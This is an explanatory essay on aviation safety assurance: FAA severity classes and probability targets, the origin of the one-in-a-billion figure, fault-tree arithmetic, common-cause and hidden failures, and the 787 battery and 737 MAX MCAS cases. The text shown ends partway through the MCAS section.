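# Component-level and system-level safety assurance in aviation and AI

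## What aircraft certification asks of parts and of the whole aircraft

Safety assurance means showing that a machine is acceptably unlikely to harm people. In civil aviation, engineers do this at two levels. They show that a component, such as a turbine disc, a wing spar or a piece of software, meets a fixed standard of design, testing or development. For a system, they estimate how often combinations of failures would endanger the aircraft and compare the estimate with a permitted maximum. Engineers also offer both kinds of argument for machines that contain a model trained on data, such as driverless cars.

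### Certificates, parts and systems

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. To get one, the manufacturer must show that the design meets published airworthiness standards. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the standards for airliners and other large aircraft are in part 25 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a similar set of standards, CS-25, and a manufacturer that wants approval from both regulators must satisfy both sets. Within part 25, § 25.1309 sets the general safety requirement for onboard equipment and systems. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, explains how to meet it. The circular describes one acceptable way to comply, but it is not law, and a manufacturer may propose another.

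The FAA circular distinguishes several levels of hardware. A piece of equipment is a physical object that mechanics can install and remove, such as a hydraulic pump. A system is a combination of equipment and smaller items that together perform a function, such as supplying hydraulic pressure to the flight controls. The FAA defines failure conditions at the level above these, which is the whole aircraft with the people in it. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, its occupants or other people to which one or more failures or errors contribute, given the phase of flight and the conditions outside.

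The distinction matters because the severity of a part's failure depends on the circumstances. A thrust reverser redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing, but the same movement in flight may bring the aircraft down. Severity ratings and probability targets therefore apply to the failure condition, such as deployment in flight, rather than to the part.

### Random failures and design errors

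A random failure is a physical breakdown whose frequency engineers can estimate from many similar units. A pump, for example, eventually stops delivering pressure as its seals harden and its bearings loosen. Nobody can say which pump will fail next, but an operator with many pumps can count the failures. If a thousand pumps run for 10,000 hours each and twenty wear out, the failure rate is 20 in 10 million hours, or two per million hours. The estimate holds for the next thousand pumps as long as the factory builds them, and the airlines use them, in much the same way.

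A design error is a mistake in requirements, design or code that is present in every unit from the day of delivery. For example, if a flight computer's code mishandles one combination of airspeed and flap setting, every copy will go wrong whenever that combination occurs. Engineers learn little about such an error from counting failed units, since the units are all alike and only the circumstances vary. The usual remedy for random failures is to carry a spare, which works for pumps because two worn ones will rarely fail in the same hour. It does not help with a design error, because two computers running the same code will encounter the same airspeed and flap setting together.

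The FAA distinguishes failures from errors, which may cause failures but are not failures themselves. A failure is an occurrence after which a component no longer works as intended. An error is a mistake by the flight crew, by maintenance staff or in development, so the term covers more than design errors. For simple systems, developers may find their mistakes by exhaustive testing and inspection. For complex ones, exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states the system can enter, or impractical because it would take too many tests. Developers may then use a disciplined process. Its strictness, called the development assurance level, depends on how severe a malfunction could be.

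### Five classes of severity

An applicant for a type certificate starts with a functional hazard assessment, a systematic review of what each function of the aircraft does and what would happen if it failed or malfunctioned. The applicant then assigns each resulting failure condition to one of five classes. The FAA circular pairs the classes with probability terms and numbers as follows.

| Severity class | Typical effects | Probability term | Probability target (average per flight hour, order of magnitude) |
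|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | At most inconvenience to passengers or cabin crew | None | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more crew workload; distress and possibly injuries among passengers | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins; a crew too burdened to work reliably; serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
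| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

*System Safety Assessments* (2024), an FAA rule that amended part 25 in August 2024, defines in words the probability terms for the three most severe classes of failure condition. These definitions are legally binding, while the numerical probabilities are guidance. The FAA does not expect a remote failure condition to occur on every aircraft of a type, though it may occur several times across a number of them. An extremely remote condition may occur a few times in the entire operational life of all aircraft of the type, and an extremely improbable one should not occur at all in that time.

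The verbal descriptions of these probabilities match the numbers fairly well. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft of one type, each flying 50,000 hours before retirement, would fly 50 million hours in total. A failure condition with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour would occur about 500 times in that fleet, or on average once for every two aircraft. At 10⁻⁷, the expected number of occurrences across the whole fleet is five. At 10⁻⁹, it is 0.05, so the condition would never occur in most such fleets.

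The targets are average probabilities per flight hour, which the FAA defines as the number of times the condition is expected to occur over the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft are expected to fly. Data on component failure rates are not usually precise enough for accurate estimates, so the FAA may accept a result within a factor of three of either of the two strictest targets as "on the order of" that target, such as a calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ for a target of 10⁻⁹.

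The class assigned to a failure condition determines how strict a target it must meet, and assigning it is a judgment. The FAA calls the classification "necessarily qualitative", and the borders between classes are partly convention. In the catastrophic class, "multiple" deaths means two or more, so a condition that would kill a single passenger and leave the aircraft able to land can count as hazardous, with a target a hundred times looser. Transport Canada Civil Aviation, the Canadian regulator, objected during the rulemaking and wanted any death to count as catastrophic. The FAA refused, saying the change would be inconsistent with its own past findings, industry practice and EASA's definition.

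### The single-failure rule

The FAA rule requires that each catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and, separately, that it not result from a single failure. The applicant must assume that any one element, component or connection will fail during any flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The rule therefore does not allow a design in which the failure of one valve would cause a crash, even if the valve has a documented failure rate of one per ten billion hours.

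This requirement is older than the probability targets. According to the FAA, regulators in the early years of aviation judged systems by a "single fault" criterion or by fail-safe design, in which the designer assumes that single failures will happen. The FAA added probability targets to its guidance in 1982, when aircraft had many more functions on which survival depended. It wanted to check whether the redundancy in these complicated systems was adequate, and it intended the targets to supplement the older approach.

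The FAA counts as a single failure any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent of one another. One fire could destroy two hydraulic lines that run through the same bay, so losing both counts as a single failure. The circular lists many such common causes, including leaking fluids, loss of a shared power supply, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. An applicant could therefore hardly call the two computers with the same bug independent, however reliable their hardware is.

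The rule has narrow exceptions. An applicant may disregard a failure mode if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude without hesitation that it would not occur, but the FAA forbids using probabilities to argue this. An applicant also need not assume that a single failure coincides with an outside condition that is itself extremely remote. The rule does not cover some hardware, such as the aircraft's primary structure and engine rotors that burst, for which regulators set fixed standards elsewhere.

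Regulators and manufacturers disagree about whether a single failure should count regardless of its probability, which depends on how far they trust a calculated probability for one part when there is no second part as backup. The 2024 amendment included a companion section, § 25.302, on the loads that failing systems can put on the structure. Bombardier, Airbus and Transport Canada argued that an applicant should be free to leave a single failure out of that analysis after showing it to be extremely improbable, while Boeing wanted single failures included. The FAA kept them in, citing its 1988 guidance that a condition resulting from one failure mode of one device cannot, in general, be considered extremely improbable. It also held that leaving such failures out would reduce safety. The corresponding European text does not mention single failures explicitly.

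### Hidden failures and the 2024 rule

A design that takes two failures to cause an accident offers little protection if the first can go unnoticed. In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with undetected contamination in a thrust reverser control valve. A short circuit was the second failure, the reverser deployed in flight, and 223 people died. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the proposal that led to the 2024 rule, cites the crash as an example of what the old regulations did not prevent. The proposal distinguishes average risk, which is the risk on a typical flight across all aircraft of a model, from specific risk, which is the risk on one flight when a particular condition is present. A fleet's average risk can be very low even when a few of its aircraft are one failure away from a catastrophe.

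Since the amendment took effect in September 2024, applicants have had to eliminate significant latent failures (hidden failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition) as far as practical, and otherwise to ensure they stay hidden only briefly. The FAA exempts systems that would meet their targets even with the hidden failure already present. A stricter test applies where two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The applicant must show that further fault tolerance is impractical, that the remaining risk is remote once a hidden failure has occurred, and that the probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with any one active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000. In the FAA's example, if the hidden failure is present with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the other failure may occur about once in a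 million flight hours, which meets the overall target because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹.

For severity classes, the 2024 amendment to § 25.1309 mostly turned existing practice into law. The earlier rule had two tiers. A failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing had to be "extremely improbable", and any other that reduced the capability of the aircraft or the crew had to be "improbable", a band that ran from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹. The new rule splits that band into major and hazardous, and it explicitly bans catastrophic single failures. The FAA says it had already accepted the finer classes case by case for more than a decade, and EASA had written the same recommendations into its standards in 2003.

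### Where one in a billion comes from

The strictest target goes back to the 1960s, when the British civil aviation authority helped write a certification standard for Concorde and wanted to divide the risk of an accident among its causes. The FAA sets out the three-step reasoning in an appendix to its circular.

1. The British authority put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶.
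2. It roughly estimated that 10 per cent of those accidents came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. That leaves 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all such hazards together.
3. It assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions in its systems and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The Concorde standard stopped after the second step, with a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ for all catastrophic conditions together. It gave numbers to the lesser classes but none to an individual catastrophic condition, because the fail-safe principle took priority. Under that principle, no single failure should foreseeably cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability. During certification the authority found it onerous and somewhat impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the results. To avoid this, it gave each catastrophic condition an equal share of the ceiling,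 10⁻⁹, and this method entered the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, the national code for other aircraft. Even there, the 10⁻⁹ figure did not apply to catastrophes that a single failure could cause. The FAA adopted the scheme in its first circular on the subject in September 1982, and the numbers have not changed since.

Only the first of these inputs resembles a measurement. The 10 per cent was a rough estimate, and the hundred was a convenient number that made the calculation tractable. The present rule applies the 10⁻⁹ target to each catastrophic failure condition and sets no limit on their sum. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the target, would have a combined probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, three times what the Concorde standard allowed. If most of the 300 were far below the target, the total could instead fall within the old limit.

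The FAA justifies keeping the 10⁻⁹ figure, despite its history, on the grounds that the safety systems have achieved in service "continues to be acceptable". That is a fair argument for the combination of fail-safe design, judgment and numerical targets under which those aircraft were approved. It is much weaker evidence that 10⁻⁹ is the right figure, because no fleet has flown under that figure alone.

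### What the number does not cover

The FAA restricts how the targets can be used, though popular accounts of "one in a billion" tend to omit the restrictions. The numbers serve only to evaluate "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard. This phrase, from the Concorde standard, evidently means contributors to which an engineer can attach a rate, in practice mostly random failures. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to the mistakes of flight crews or mechanics, and for design errors in complex systems it accepts development assurance, as described above. A calculated 10⁻⁹ therefore leaves out much of what causes crashes, and the FAA states that the values are neither goals nor expectations for the accident rate.

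Judgment also takes precedence over the calculated probability. An applicant who calculates 10⁻⁹ for a failure condition has not complied with the rule if relevant experience indicates that the condition can occur. The FAA generally considers a calculation alone insufficient to show that a condition is extremely improbable, because the analysis contains too much variability and uncertainty. It also wants applicants to justify their assumptions and data sources. For a very simple and conventional installation, however, experienced engineers may conclude without any calculation that a catastrophic condition is extremely improbable, based on redundancy, separation between channels and a good service record.

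### A common summary and three questions

Aircraft certification sets probability targets for failure conditions at the level of the whole aircraft, while a wing spar, a turbine disc and a flight-control program each have to meet a fixed standard. People who explain aviation safety to outsiders often say that statistics work for the aircraft but not for its parts. This is partly right, but it conflates three questions that require different evidence.

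Engineers have a usable failure rate for a part, such as a pump, valve or relay, only if enough similar parts have run for long enough and somebody has recorded the failures.

To calculate the probability that a whole system will fail, engineers need usable failure rates for its parts and a correct account of how the parts' failures combine, which they usually draw up as a fault tree. The result is reliable only if failures that look independent really are.

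That figure can be checked against experience only if a fleet eventually flies enough hours for its record to confirm or refute the calculation.

A manufacturer may know the failure rate of a valve very well and still have no way to check the figure for the system that contains it. A regulator may impose a fixed standard on a part even when there is good data on its failure rate, for reasons unrelated to that data. The evidence for parts and systems also becomes available at different times. Failure rates for parts can come from earlier aircraft, before the new design exists. The manufacturer must have the system figure ready when it applies for approval, before the new type has carried any passengers.

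## Combining part failure rates into a system figure

Engineers calculate a system figure by combining the failure rates that airlines and suppliers have recorded for parts such as pumps, valves and circuit boards. The arithmetic is short, and most of the effort goes into working out which failures can happen together.

### The order of the assessment

Engineers begin with the functional hazard assessment described above, before deciding how the aircraft will perform each function. They ask, for example, what losing braking on landing would do to the aircraft, without yet considering whether a valve or a computer might cause it. The resulting severity classes set the probability targets, and engineers revise them as the design develops.

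The severity class of a failure condition determines how much analysis it needs. For a minor failure condition, the FAA normally accepts a review of the design and installation that confirms the function is independent of others. For a major one, a comparison with a similar system already in service may be enough. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions usually need a detailed quantitative analysis.

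Next, in a preliminary system safety assessment, engineers divide each target into failure budgets for the parts of a proposed design. Suppose the loss of a function may occur at most once in a billion one-hour flights, and two independent channels perform that function. Each channel may then fail about once in 32,000 flights, because 1/32,000 multiplied by itself is roughly one in a billion. The manufacturer can pass this budget to a supplier as a requirement. If no supplier can meet it, the designers can still add a channel or a monitor cheaply.

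In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail (a valve may stick open, stick closed or leak) and trace the effects on the system and the aircraft. The FAA does not consider it practical to do this exhaustively for every piece of equipment built from modern microcircuits. Analysts may instead consider how each function of a unit can fail, for example by giving no output or a wrong one. This makes the results less certain, but analysts can compensate by assuming that every failure of the unit leads to the failure condition being analyzed. Analyses of single components also tend to cover only the dominant ways of failing, so they could miss, in the FAA's example, an intermittent short circuit that defeats the monitor on the same signal.

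A fault tree starts from a failure condition and works down to the combinations of part failures that would cause it. The bottom-up analysis supplies the part failures for the tree, and the tree shows engineers where an obscure failure could do the most damage.

In the final system safety assessment, engineers compare the finished design's calculated failure probabilities with the targets. They then examine the assessments of all the systems together, because one generator may supply several systems, and failure conditions that are minor or major individually may be catastrophic in combination. ARP 4761, a guide from the standards body SAE International, describes the methods for all these steps, and the FAA accepts them when applicants use them correctly.

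### Where part failure rates come from

The FAA wants applicants to base failure rates on the service history of the same or similar components in the same or a similar environment, where that history exists. The rate should include failures from all causes and describe the middle of a component's life, after early failures from manufacturing defects have tapered off and before wear sets in. During that period the rate, usually written λ, is roughly constant. The probability of failure in a time t is then 1 − e^(−λt), which is almost exactly λt when λt is small. A part with a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour therefore has about a 10⁻⁵ probability of failing in a one-hour flight. If a part would wear out within the aircraft's life, engineers can schedule its replacement before wear raises the failure rate.

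A pump's record on one airliner is good evidence about the same pump on another only if both run under similar loads, at similar temperatures and for similar periods. The FAA asks applicants to allow for differences in operating conditions. An applicant that cannot validate data that matter to the result should make the analysis or the design more conservative, or show that the conclusion does not depend on the uncertain value. It may later use service data to justify relaxing the extra caution, for example with longer intervals between checks. New technology has the shortest record, and Boeing's failure-rate estimate for the 787's lithium-ion batteries proved far too optimistic. In 2014 the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, recommended giving FAA engineers written guidance and training to ensure that applicants justify their assumptions and data for new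 technology. The FAA cites this recommendation among its reasons for the 2024 guidance.

The calculations also use probabilities for weather and flight conditions, which can be even less certain than the rates for parts. The FAA lists accepted values in its circular, sometimes with an older value beside a newer one. For a flight condition that requires a stall warning, the older value is one in 100 flights, while a 2017 study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre gives four in a million, which is 2,500 times lower.

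### AND gates and OR gates

The branches of a fault tree meet at gates. At an AND gate, the event above occurs only if all the events below it occur. If those events are independent, engineers multiply their probabilities. At an OR gate, the event above occurs if any of the events below it occurs, and engineers add the probabilities. For two events, the exact result is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), but the last term is negligible when both probabilities are small.

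Consider an aircraft with two channels that send commands to its control surfaces, where losing both channels would be catastrophic. In a one-hour flight, each channel's computer has a probability of 8 × 10⁻⁶ of failing, and its power supply has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶. A channel fails if either part fails, so an OR gate gives 8 × 10⁻⁶ + 2 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁵. The aircraft loses control only if both channels fail, so an AND gate gives 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is a tenth of the target of 10⁻⁹.

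A minimal cut set is a combination of part failures that causes the failure condition, but would not if any one of those failures were removed. This tree has four, since either part of the first channel can combine with either part of the second. Real trees may have many more. The exact formula for the total probability of 30 cut sets has over a billion terms, according to *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*, an essay on the mathematics website MathPages. Engineers therefore often add up the probabilities of the cut sets instead, which can overstate the total but never understate it.

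The figure of 10⁻¹⁰ assumes that the channels fail independently. Suppose that 1 per cent of channel failures have a cause that disables both, such as overheating in a shared equipment bay. The probability of losing both this way is 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷. Independent failures add only about 10⁻¹⁰, so the total is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the target.

Better parts help only to a limited extent. If each channel became ten times more reliable and the shared fraction stayed at 1 per cent, the result would be about 10⁻⁸, still ten times the target. A third channel in the same bay would not help if the heat disabled all three. With the original channels, the design meets the target only if fewer than about 1 in 11,000 channel failures have a shared cause. Even then, the shared cause would break the single-failure rule.

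### Searching for common causes

The FAA warns that independence "may not exist in the practical sense" and recommends three kinds of study to check it.

In a zonal safety analysis, engineers go through the aircraft one area at a time and consider how each item could affect its neighbours. They check how cables and pipes are routed and supported, how much clearance there is between them, and what mistakes installers and mechanics might make there. A leak that one system could tolerate may be much more serious if the fluid reaches another system's wiring. In 1985, a repaired pressure bulkhead at the rear of a Japan Air Lines Boeing 747's cabin failed. The escaping air tore off the fin and severed components of all four hydraulic systems, which were close together in the tail. The crash killed 520 of the 524 people on board.

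A particular risk analysis starts with an event outside the systems under study, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre, lightning, a fire or fragments from a disintegrating engine rotor. Engineers trace the damage through the aircraft to find where it would disable equipment that the fault tree treats as independent. For example, if one rotor fragment could cut both copies of a data cable, they can move one of them.

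In a common mode analysis, engineers check whether one mistake or condition could cause all the failures whose probabilities they multiplied at each AND gate. For example, two computers may contain resistors from the same faulty batch, or a mechanic may make the same adjustment error on both. Both may also follow the same wrong specification, and even independently written software versions can share mistakes.

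These studies usually lead to changes in the design or maintenance instructions, and seldom to a measured value for the shared fraction. The changes can remove the common causes that engineers think of, but the fault tree has no term for a common cause that nobody identified.

### Failures that stay hidden

The two-channel calculation also assumes that both channels were working at take-off. This may be false for a backup that operates only when the primary fails, because it could have been broken for weeks without anyone noticing.

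Suppose that the primary and the backup each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and that mechanics test the backup every 1,000 hours. The probability that the backup has failed is close to zero just after a test and rises almost steadily to 10⁻⁵ × 1,000, or 1 per cent, just before the next. On average, the backup is unavailable 0.5 per cent of the time. The aircraft therefore loses both at an average rate of 10⁻⁵ × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, fifty times the target for a catastrophic condition.

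If mechanics test the backup every 20 hours instead, its average unavailability falls to 10⁻⁴ and the result is 10⁻⁹ per hour. The improvement comes entirely from the maintenance schedule, since the parts are no more reliable than before. The calculation therefore assumes that mechanics do each test correctly and on time. The FAA allows this assumption for reasonable tasks, provided applicants also consider the effects of foreseeable maintenance errors.

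MathPages shows that if the failures of both parts can stay hidden over the same interval T, the average probability that both have failed is (λ₁T)(λ₂T)/3. The factor is one third because the probability grows with the square of the time since the last check. The correct factor in a fault tree is one third where both failures can stay hidden and one half where only one can.

The 2024 rules on latent failures limit these hidden periods directly. The FAA most prefers equipment that detects the failure and alerts the crew. If that is impractical, the design should include checks that the pilots start or the system runs automatically, for example at power-up or before the first flight of the day. The FAA prefers these checks to scheduled maintenance at long intervals. Applicants can generally show that they have minimised the hidden period by keeping the failure rate multiplied by the period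 to 1 in 1,000 or less. For the backup above, that would allow 100 hours between checks, but the overall target requires a shorter interval. The FAA accepts a longer hidden period if a shorter one would require complicated maintenance beside the runway or at the gate, where mechanics are more likely to make mistakes.

In an example from the FAA's *Draft AC 25.1309-1B* (2022), the fault tree for a catastrophic condition gives a total probability of 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a one-hour flight. This meets the target, but the design fails both of the numerical tests for latent failures that the new rules add.

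- One hidden part has a failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a check every 1,000 hours. Its probability of having failed reaches 4 in 1,000, four times the limit. The failure that would combine with it is so rare (10⁻⁷ per hour) that the pair contributes only 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.
- Another hidden part has a probability of only 1 in 100,000 of having failed. Once it has, however, either of two further failures would be catastrophic, and their combined rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour against a limit of 10⁻⁵.

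An applicant therefore can no longer use one very reliable part to compensate for another that goes unchecked for too long. In this example the FAA uses the probability on the last flight before a check, which is twice the average over the interval between checks.

Several working groups of regulators and manufacturers had proposed inconsistent limits on latent failures, so the FAA asked for a common set of recommendations in 2006 and received it in 2010. EASA adopted the recommendations in January 2020, more than four years before the FAA did. The FAA rule also requires manufacturers to list the necessary checks among an aircraft's airworthiness limitations, which are mandatory. Before the FAA rule, manufacturers set such inspections by industry practice.

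### The average probability per flight hour

The probability of a failure condition varies from flight to flight as hidden failures accumulate and mechanics find them. The FAA describes four steps for combining these probabilities into one figure that an applicant can compare with the target.

1. Estimate the length and profile of an average flight for the fleet.
2. Calculate the probability of the failure condition on each flight, given the time since the last check of each part.
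3. Add these probabilities over a representative period, such as the life of the aircraft, and divide by the number of flights.
4. Divide the result by the average flight time in hours.

With two-hour flights and the 1,000-hour check, the primary has a 2 × 10⁻⁵ probability of failing on a flight, and the backup is unavailable on an average of 0.5 per cent of flights. The average probability of losing both is therefore 10⁻⁷ per flight, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, as before.

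When mechanics check both channels before every flight, the hourly probability of losing both rises with the length of the flight. On a ten-hour flight, each channel has a 10⁻⁴ probability of failing, so the probability of losing both is 10⁻⁸ per flight, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. This hourly figure is ten times that for a one-hour flight with the same equipment, because the second channel has more time to fail before landing.

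Appendix F of the circular gives the formulas for these steps. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, whose unnamed author says he helped write the latest update of ARP 4761, argues that the FAA got the third step wrong. By his account, the 2022 draft and the European guidance both average the probability of the failure condition over all the flights, as the third step requires. After public comment on the draft, the FAA rewrote the formula for parts whose condition is unknown at take-off. The new version divides the probability for one unspecified flight by the total number of flights. The article concludes that nobody can carry out the calculation as written.

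The published formula does have this gap. Choosing the last flight before a check makes it work, but it then gives the average rate at which new failures arise and leaves out how long they persist. The critic suspects that the FAA intended such a rate and argues that it is a poor measure of danger. In his example, a hidden condition that leaves an aircraft one failure from catastrophe arises seven times in the life of a fleet. The rate is the same whether each occurrence lasts ten flights, exposing 70 flights in total, or 10,000 flights, exposing 70,000.

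Whether a design complies can depend on whether the calculation uses a part's failure rate or its average probability of being out of action. Suppose a protective device fails unnoticed once in a million hours, flights last nine hours, and mechanics check the device every 9,000 hours. If its loss is a major failure condition, the target is 10⁻⁵ per hour. The device's failure rate, 10⁻⁶ per hour, meets the target. Its average probability of being out of action is about 0.45 per cent per flight, or 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour over nine hours, which is fifty times the target.

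The circular supports both interpretations. The FAA defines the average probability by the number of times a condition is predicted to occur, which most naturally means a rate, but in its limits on latent failures it multiplies the rate by the time a failure can persist. The critic has the better argument about safety, because a device that stays broken for longer leaves more flights unprotected. The two interpretations give the same answer for a catastrophe that occurs as soon as the last part fails. The circular is not binding, so applicants can propose the earlier formula.

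A second disagreement concerns failure conditions that matter only in one phase of flight, such as landing. The FAA tells applicants to divide the probability per flight by one hour, whatever the flight's length, so that a long flight does not make the risk look smaller. If the probability is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight and flights last five hours, the FAA's method gives 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, while dividing by the real flight time gives 10⁻⁹. MathPages objects that the division is meant to put short-range and long-range aircraft on an equal footing in deaths per passenger-mile, and that it does not matter for this purpose when in the flight a failure occurs. The right method depends on whether regulators want to limit the risk of each landing or of each mile travelled.

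### Why independence carries most of the argument

Engineers can get a very low system failure rate from ordinary parts by multiplying the parts' failure probabilities. If a system has two channels that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, airlines can easily measure that rate. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have about three failures a year in each channel. Airlines could not measure the rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for both channels failing together, because the same fleet would average one double failure in more than 30,000 years. The same reasoning applies to twin-engine airliners, since a double engine failure is far rarer than a single one.

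The result is much less sensitive to errors in the failure rates than to wrongly assuming that the channels fail independently. If both channels failed three times as often as the engineers believed, the probability of losing both would be 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, still within the target. If the rates were right but 1 per cent of failures had a common cause, the true probability would be a thousand times the calculated one.

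Service records can seldom show whether the channels are independent enough. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one channel failure in 11,000 has a shared cause, engineers would need to see about 33,000 channel failures with no shared cause among them. At 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, that would take more than three billion hours of channel operation. For a new design, engineers have to base the case for independence on the physical separation of the channels, their separate power supplies and a search for common causes of failure.

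## When the calculation was wrong: the 787 battery and the 737 MAX

A safety assessment can go wrong before engineers calculate any probabilities. They first have to judge what a failure would lead to, and that judgment determines the structure of the fault tree and the target that applies. Boeing misjudged the consequences of a failure on two airliners. It assumed that a short circuit inside one cell of the 787's battery would affect only that cell, and that 737 MAX pilots would quickly correct an unwanted movement of the tail.

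### The 787 battery: prediction and observation

The Boeing 787, which airlines first received in 2011, has two large lithium-ion batteries of the same model. The main battery powers selected electrical equipment, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. Each battery has eight cells. When a cell overheats, a disc in its casing bursts and the cell vents, releasing hot gas and flammable liquid.

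Boeing classed battery venting with smoke but no fire as hazardous, with a target of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, and venting with fire as catastrophic, with a target of 10⁻⁹. According to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the first battery fire, Boeing predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, which equals the target for hazardous events.

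The figure came from GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the batteries. It had about 14,000 cells of a similar design in industrial use and knew of no failures among them. Because a record without failures does not show that the rate is zero, GS Yuasa calculated an upper limit on the rate at a chosen confidence level. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014), the report on the second event, criticises the company for choosing 60 per cent when 90 or 95 per cent is usual. With no failures in T hours, the upper limit is −ln(1 − C)/T, where C is the confidence level. This gives 0.92/T at 60 per cent and 3.0/T at 95 per cent, so using 95 per cent would have made the estimate about 3.3 times as high.

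On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston, and a mechanic saw flames at the battery for the auxiliary power unit. Nine days later, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed as the aircraft climbed over Japan. The crew diverted to Takamatsu, where four passengers suffered minor injuries on the evacuation slides. By then, the worldwide 787 fleet had flown a total of fewer than 52,000 hours.

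Two events in 52,000 hours is a rate of about 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 385 times the prediction. At the predicted rate, the expected number of events in that time was 0.005, and the probability of two or more was about 1 in 74,000. Two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval, about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, is almost fifty times Boeing's prediction.

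The low confidence level therefore explains little of the error. The larger problem was whether the industrial cells were comparable to aircraft cells. The industrial cells' chemical ingredients were not identical to those of the aircraft cells, and they were not exposed to the same changes in altitude. The NTSB accepts that GS Yuasa's method was normal practice for parts under similar stresses, but it found no documented comparison of how heavily the two kinds of cell were used or in what environment.

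### The failure that spread

In its fault analysis, Boeing linked fire only to overcharging and treated a short circuit inside a cell as a cause of smoke from that cell alone. At Boston, a short circuit in one cell set off thermal runaway, in which heat drives reactions that release more heat, and this spread to the other seven cells. A single failure had produced smoke and fire, which Boeing had classed as catastrophic, although Boeing had found in its assessment no single battery failure that would be catastrophic.

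The assumption that the heat would not spread relied heavily on one test. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail into a cell of a pre-production battery to cause an internal short circuit. The cell gave off smoke, and its neighbours warmed up but did not vent. Boeing proposed leaving this kind of test out of the certification programme, and the FAA agreed.

The battery in the 2006 test lacked the wire that connects its case to the aircraft's electrical ground. Japanese investigators repeated the test on three batteries. At 30 °C, the heat spread from cell to cell in a grounded battery but not in an ungrounded one. It also spread in a grounded battery at 70 °C, the maximum operating temperature. The investigators concluded that the damaged cell swells until it touches a metal bar in the case. With the wire attached, a large current can then flow through the bar and cause arcs that heat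 the neighbouring cells. But in an NTSB test at 70 °C, every cell of an ungrounded battery went into thermal runaway, so grounding was not the only condition that mattered.

Peter Ladkin (2014), in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*, a message to a system safety mailing list, points to two earlier warnings: a battery fire at the charger's manufacturer in November 2006 and a thermal runaway in another battery in July 2009. Neither led Boeing or the FAA to revisit the assessment. Ladkin also notes that the FAA did not treat the battery as a critical component, because the aircraft had other sources of power. Those sources could replace the battery's electricity, but they could not protect the aircraft from a battery fire.

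The FAA had written a special rule for the 787 that required the battery design to prevent self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature. Boeing's battery specification contained no requirement for how the battery should behave with one cell in thermal runaway, and the certification papers did not link the FAA's rule to a test. The NTSB thinks this probably contributed to the FAA's failure to see that a test was needed.

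Investigators never established why the cells short-circuited. Boeing therefore had to make the battery safe even if a cell failed again. Besides trying to make short circuits rarer, it added insulation between the cells and put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to the outside. In January 2014 a cell vented in a modified 787 at Narita airport near Tokyo. The heat did not spread to other cells, and the gas left through the duct. That made three events in fewer than 250,000 flight hours, still more than a hundred times the predicted rate, but the last one did far less damage.

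### MCAS: one sensor and a "major" failure

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they change how the aircraft handles at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter the nose's tendency to rise. MCAS pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

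The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor read too high, the software would push the nose down in normal flight. This happened on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, killing all 157.

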